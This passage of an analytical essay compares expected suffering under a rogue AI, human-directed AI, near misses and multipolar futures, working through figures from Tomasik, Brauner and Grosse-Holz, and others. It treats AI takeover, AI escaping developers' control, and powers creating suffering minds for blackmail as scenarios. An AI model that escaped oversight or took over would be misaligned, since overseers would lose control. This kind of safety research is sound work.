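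Deals to spare workers from suffering should be among the easier ones to make, because an owner who only wants the work done loses nothing if someone else covers the extra cost. A sadist would demand a much higher price. Payments could also encourage extortion, since an owner might create miserable workers to be paid to stop.

The caring group might grow as people became richer and ran out of things to buy for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only limited support for this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Still, 6% would be more than enough to pay a 1% premium if people gave it for that purpose.

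Trade can help even if nobody cares very much about preventing suffering. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers things that many people want for moral reasons but would rather not pay for alone, such as an end to factory farming. Imagine 100 powers, each of which values a dollar spent on sparing workers from suffering at only five cents, whoever spends it. None of them will spend a dollar alone. But if all 100 agree to spend one, each gets a result it values at five dollars. Each would do better still if only the other 99 paid, so the agreement has to be enforceable.

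An agreement like this would also stop competition from weakening protections, because a burden that everyone bears puts nobody at a disadvantage. But the powers have to make it in time. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that evolutionary forces could determine the future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. A careful group whose share keeps shrinking will also have less to offer in trade over time, so it would do better to secure permanent protections early than to bargain for them year by year.

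### One power or many

A singleton has no competitors, so it can use painless workers even if they require far more resources, and it can also torment people. Competition makes both harder, because painless workers and torment for its own sake use resources that a rival would invest in growth.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of possible rulers would protect digital minds, 69% would neglect them and 1% would be cruel to them. If one ruler controlled everything, the suffering would be 0 units under a protective ruler, 100 under a neglectful one and 5,000 under a cruel one. If there were many powers instead, assume that each type starts with a share of resources equal to its share of possible rulers.

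| Illustrative future | Average suffering | Range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One power | 119 | 0 to 5,000 |
| Many powers that leave each other alone | 119 | Close to 119 |
| Many powers that compete until only the neglectful remain | 100 | Close to 100 |
| Many powers, with the careful paying the neglectful to spare their workers | 50 | Close to 50 |

Dividing power doesn't change average suffering by itself, but it removes both the best and the worst outcomes, as in the comparison between a single ruler and a broad public. Competition lowers the average slightly here because it eliminates the cruel powers along with the careful ones. If cruelty were rarer or less extreme, competition would raise average suffering, because losing the careful powers would matter more.

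Trade does much better, but the table leaves out threats, which require more than one power. If carrying out a threat is as bad as cruelty, the trading world becomes worse on average than the singleton once threats use more than about 1.4% of all resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise think that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value, though they admit they haven't studied the problem in depth.

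The figures for futures with many powers also depend on the assumption that the powers' values differ. If they all inherit the same indifference to digital minds, there is no group that cares about those minds for the others to trade with, so dividing power offers little protection against neglect.

Tomasik argues that evolutionary competition is unstable and will probably end in a singleton, through either conquest or a lasting agreement among the competitors. An agreement could preserve protections that the careful powers had bargained for. After a conquest, protections would depend on the winner's values, and a long competition would favour a winner that had devoted few resources to its workers. If it had neglected them only to survive, it could start protecting them once it had no rivals.

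## Published comparisons and what their numbers rest on

Tomasik estimates how much suffering to expect in two of the three futures, one with a typical rogue AI and one with a "human-inspired AI", which acts on human values. Negative figures stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering that the AI prevents. He calls the estimates made up and gives them in arbitrary units, so a figure of −20 means only that he expects a quarter as much suffering from that source as from one he puts at −80. He doesn't add the figures up, so the totals in the last row are simple sums.

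| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and other research | −80 | −60 |
| Enlarging the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | −10 | |
| Wild animals on Earth and other planets | | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
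| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Ways to reduce suffering that nobody can imagine yet | | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

An empty cell means that he gives no figure, and he puts a question mark after the −10.

Tomasik expects empathy to make research less painful, just as it has led people to look for kinder ways to experiment on animals. Empathy might also lead to more humane subroutines, but he still gives human-inspired AI the higher figure for subroutine suffering, because human values are more complicated than paperclips and satisfying them may take more of the intelligent components that could suffer.

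The biggest difference between the columns comes from simulations that people would want for their own sake. His examples include violent video games with conscious monsters, and a party where spiders on the ceiling eat insects that nobody cares about. He doesn't think most simulations would contain intense suffering, but the figure is large because people might run a vast number of them, while an AI with random values would have less reason to. Sadists account for only −15, although he thinks humans are both more sadistic and more empathetic than most AIs.

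The entries for enlarging the universe cover the chance that an AI could change physics to make room for more computation. Tomasik thinks humans would probably want to do this too, though some might object to re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos.

These figures are all expected suffering, not probabilities, and they don't show which entries are large enough to be s-risks. If one unit were a thousand times all the suffering in Earth's past, even the −0.2 for wild animals would be 200 times that past suffering. Both futures might then be almost certain to contain an s-risk, and comparing the probability of an s-risk in each wouldn't show which was worse.

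### What would reverse the ranking

On these figures, the human-inspired AI causes about 9% more suffering than the rogue AI. That is a very small gap for estimates this rough, and some reasonable changes to the estimates reverse it while others make it much wider.

| Change to the figures | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −210 | −228.2 | Human-inspired |
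| Nobody can enlarge the universe | −110 | −158.2 | Human-inspired |
| Valued simulations count for −50 | −210 | −178.2 | Rogue |
| Humans find no unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | −210 | −278.2 | Human-inspired |
| The rogue AI is a minimizer | −60 | −228.2 | Human-inspired |

The ranking reverses if the simulations that people value count for less than 81.8 units of suffering instead of 100, or if the rogue AI's research causes more than 98.2 units instead of 80. Neither change is large, given that the original values were made up.

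The minimizer's total is lower because it would try to shrink the universe if it could. Tomasik suggests replacing the rogue AI's −100 with about +50, assuming that expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it.

Both AIs cause suffering through subroutines, research and the enlargement of the universe. These three sources total −200 for the rogue AI and −160 for the human-inspired one, which does better on the three combined but worse on subroutines. The human-inspired AI comes out worse overall because of things that only people would want, which add 118.2 units of suffering. The unforeseen discoveries offset less than half of that.

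This makes the ranking sensitive to how alien a misaligned AI would be. Tomasik's rogue AI has goals unrelated to human ones, but an AI that learned from human writing might share some human interests, including an interest in simulating people. If such an AI caused even 16% as much of the distinctively human suffering as the human-inspired AI does, it would be the worse of the two.

The averages also conceal that the ranking depends on whether physics allows the universe to be enlarged. If there were a 10% chance that it does, the rogue AI's −100 would average a 90% chance of zero and a 10% chance of −1,000, and the human-inspired AI's −70 would average a 90% chance of zero and a 10% chance of −700. The human-inspired AI would be worse if enlargement were impossible, with 158.2 units of suffering against 110, but the rogue AI would be worse if it were possible, with 1,110 against 858.2.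 People who agreed with every entry in the original table could therefore still rank the futures differently because they disagreed about physics.

To see how little an 18.2-unit gap means, treat each entry as the middle of a bell curve whose standard deviation is half the size of the entry. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 65 for the rogue AI's total and 74 for the human-inspired AI's. For the gap between them it is

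**√(65² + 74²) ≈ 99**

The human-inspired AI would then have about a 57% chance of being worse, which is close to even. Real errors would not be independent, though. For example, if digital minds can't suffer, most of the suffering in both columns disappears.

The table has no column for two kinds of future, including the near miss, which Tomasik discusses separately without giving it a number. He thinks people would probably notice and fix such a failure if they were still in control.

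A column for a multipolar future would have to add the suffering from wars and threats, and subtract whatever the powers prevented by trading with each other. If trade halved the human-inspired AI's suffering from subroutines, research and valued simulations, it would remove 95 units. Several human-directed powers would then be worse than one only if conflict added more than 95 units. There is no evidence for how much suffering trade would prevent or conflict would add.

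### Are future agents' values likely to be bad?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare values instead of listing sources of suffering. They ask whether the aims of whoever settles space will be similar to, opposite to or unrelated to the aims we would have after careful reflection. Because so many aims are possible, an agent that disagrees with us is much more likely to want something we don't care about than to want exactly what we hate. For example, a paperclip maximizer has no particular dislike of flourishing lives.

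They therefore expect future agents to devote far more resources to minds designed for happiness than to minds designed for suffering. They think such minds could largely determine how good the future is, because a mind designed to feel intensely would produce much more feeling from the same resources than a worker designed for a task. The human brain uses only about a fifth of the body's energy, and intense experiences use only a small part of that.

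The argument is good evidence that deliberate torment would be rare, but not that suffering would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that agents with unrelated aims could cause devastating side effects, and give factory farming as an example. Their favourable verdict on human space settlement also weighs happiness against suffering. An s-risk need not be bad on balance, so their verdict could be right even if the future contains astronomical suffering. They say that people who care much more about preventing suffering than creating happiness could reach the opposite verdict.

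Whether a model finds the future good or bad can depend on uncertain assumptions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a mathematical model of today's world projected into space, with many more humans, farmed animals and wild animals. This future has a positive value if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human with 85 billion neurons counts 850,000 times as much as an insect with 100,000 under the first rule, but only about 920 times as much under the second. Under the second rule, the suffering of small wild animals therefore outweighs the happiness of people. They had low confidence in several of the model's other assumptions, and changing those could reverse the result again.

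They think human-inspired space settlement would be better than a misaligned AI on nearly all moral views. An AI with aims unrelated to human values would probably create many digital minds as tools and wouldn't care how they felt. This ranking conflicts with the total from Tomasik's figures, although he too expects human empathy to help.

They also give made-up numbers for how space settlement looks to someone who mainly wants to prevent bad things. It scores −100 if indifferent actors carry it out and −10 if good actors do. But the good actors have exactly the values that we would have after ideal reflection, which is a demanding assumption to make about people who happen to control an AI. The example also has no cruel actors, so any mixture of good and indifferent actors scores better than −100, and a human-directed future could never come out worse than an indifferent AI.

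Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the numbers to show why leaving difficult decisions to future generations may not help much. If good actors decided that settling space was a mistake, they could stay at home, which would raise their score from −10 to 0. The indifferent actors would go anyway and still score −100. If each kind of actor is equally likely to be in charge, the average improves only from −55 to −50, because the people who would correct a mistake are mostly those who would have done little harm anyway.

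The disagreement with Tomasik's total largely depends on whether people would treat digital minds so much better that it made up for creating more of them. If a human-directed civilisation ran twenty times as many sentient minds as a paperclip maximizer, it would have to reduce the average suffering of each mind by 95% to keep total suffering the same. That might be easy if people cared and painless designs took few extra resources, but it would be much harder if most of the minds were insects and monsters that nobody thought of as minds.

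Brauner and Grosse-Holz also briefly consider conflict, and accept that an indifferent power might create suffering minds to blackmail an altruistic one, especially in a multipolar world. They expect this to use few resources because uncooperative behaviour harms everyone. But since these minds would be designed to suffer, a small share of resources spent on them could matter more than a large share spent on ordinary workers.

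### Verdicts without numbers

DiGiovanni assesses what alignment would change but doesn't rank the futures. An unaligned AI might run many computations that suffer to carry out complex plans, and be especially willing to start conflicts. Solving alignment would reduce both dangers and leave people in a better position to think carefully before settling space.

He weighs this against the risks of near misses, of malevolent people with obedient AI, and of an AI that spreads sentient life without preventing serious suffering in it. He concludes that work on alignment is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. An intervention is robust if it helps under a wide range of reasonable assumptions. Alignment work could fall short of that standard and still be beneficial on average, so his conclusion doesn't mean that he thinks it is harmful.

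Other writers compare different things. Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, but he is judging how bad each would be overall. His comparison also involves a person who has seized power, whereas Tomasik's human-inspired AI serves humanity more broadly. If a sadistic dictator were more likely, Tomasik's −15 for sadists would become more negative. At −150, ten times the current figure, the human-inspired total would be −363.2, and no single change to the other entries in that column would alter the ranking. Leighton and Veldran put most emphasis on AI that locks in flawed human values, partly because they think policymakers have overlooked it.

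| Author | Date | Futures compared | Quantity | Ranking | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | Begun in 2014, later revised | Rogue AI and human-inspired AI | Expected suffering in arbitrary units | Human-inspired AI slightly worse, if one adds up his figures | People would run very many simulations for their own sake |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | 2018 | Misaligned AI and human-inspired space settlement | Overall moral value | Misaligned AI worse | An AI with unrelated aims would neglect the minds it created |
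| DiGiovanni | 2023 or later | Futures with more and less successful alignment | S-risk, without figures | None | Alignment removes some causes of suffering and makes others likelier |
| Davidson | 2025 | AI takeover and human takeover | How bad the outcome is overall | Human takeover probably worse | Training makes AIs kinder than people who seize power |
| Leighton and Veldran | 2026 | Human misuse, misaligned AI, and AI aligned with flawed values | Risks of suffering, without figures | No formal ranking, but most emphasis on flawed values | Present values ignore a great deal of suffering |

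Only Tomasik tries to estimate which future contains the most suffering, so these rankings can't be tallied to answer that question. None of the works in the table gives the probability of an s-risk in a particular kind of future, and none ranks a multipolar future against the other two.

Baumann's estimate of at least one in a thousand is for s-risks in general, so it doesn't show whether misaligned or human-directed AI carries more of the risk. Suppose the overall risk is exactly one in a thousand and each kind of AI has a 40% chance of coming about. The chance of an s-risk could then be 0.25% in misaligned futures and zero in human-directed ones, or the reverse. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but this comparison doesn't show whether a misaligned AI or a human ruler is more likely to cause them.

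### Does alignment work reduce suffering?

Someone deciding whether to work on alignment needs to know what happens when probability moves from one future to another. Count suffering as positive, and let M be the conditional expected suffering under a misaligned AI and H the same quantity under a human-directed one. If the work moves probability *d* from misaligned to human-directed futures, expected suffering changes by

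**d × (H − M) + N**

where N is the change due to near misses. With Tomasik's totals, moving one percentage point adds 0.01 × (228.2 − 210), or 0.182 units, before counting near misses. This is less than a thousandth of either total. If valued simulations count for 50 instead of 100, the same move reduces suffering by 0.318 units. If the misaligned AI would have been a minimizer, it adds 1.682.

A small shift in probability toward near misses can outweigh differences of this size. If a near miss causes 2,100 units of suffering, ten times as much as the typical rogue AI, each percentage point of probability that moves from ordinary misalignment to near misses adds 18.9 units of expected suffering. In the case where simulations count for 50 and human direction is better, one extra point of near misses cancels the benefit of moving 59 points to human-directed futures.

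If alignment research instead mainly turns near misses into successes, each percentage point shifted removes about 18.7 units. By Tomasik's totals, that would offset moving more than a hundred points from ordinary misalignment to human direction. The effect of alignment research on near misses therefore matters far more than whether the rogue or the human-inspired total is slightly higher.

More alignment research would now arguably reduce near misses. Developers already train AI on human writing and reward it for behaving in ways people like, so even an AI that escapes their control will probably have learned what suffering is and what people want. If so, AI goals are already shifting from alien to roughly human, and further research would mostly help developers avoid mistakes. Companies also have a commercial reason to make AI do what customers ask, so some alignment research would usually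 happen anyway.

But the research might help people keep control long enough to notice mistakes, or it might produce an AI that seems so trustworthy that people give up control too early. Both outcomes are plausible, which supports DiGiovanni's caution.

The benefit of successful alignment also depends on where suffering comes from. If most comes from useful computation, an AI that cared about suffering could prevent a great deal of it by giving up some efficiency. If most comes from simulations that people enjoy, from cruelty, or from threats against those who care about suffering, alignment would do less good and might do harm.

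Preventing extinction caused by misaligned AI also differs from preventing other extinctions because, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out, a misaligned AI would probably settle space anyway, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone might leave it empty. By Tomasik's figures, replacing a rogue AI with a human-inspired one adds only 18.2 units of suffering, but replacing an empty universe with a human-inspired AI adds 228.2. These figures leave out happiness and everything else people would lose if humanity died out. They do explain why Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing extinction by misaligned AI is probably good even for someone who gives overriding weight to preventing bad things, but are less sure about preventing other extinction risks.

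The formula assumes that the work doesn't change how much suffering each kind of future contains. Some research aims to make failures less harmful instead of less frequent. Tomasik's preference for minimizers is an example. If misaligned AI had a 40% chance of taking over and one in ten of these AIs became a minimizer instead of a maximizer, expected suffering would fall by 0.4 × 0.1 × 150, or 6 units. Replacing all the misaligned takeovers with human-inspired AI would add 7.3 units of expected suffering. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI that escapes control will be a minimizer, and a minimizer might still kill everyone.

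DiGiovanni suggests that work on the worst failures may be easier than full alignment, because it requires only rough control over an AI's preferences and how it makes decisions. He adds the condition that the problem mustn't be so easy that developers would solve it anyway. Stopping malevolent people could also be easier than influencing advanced AI, because people are more predictable.
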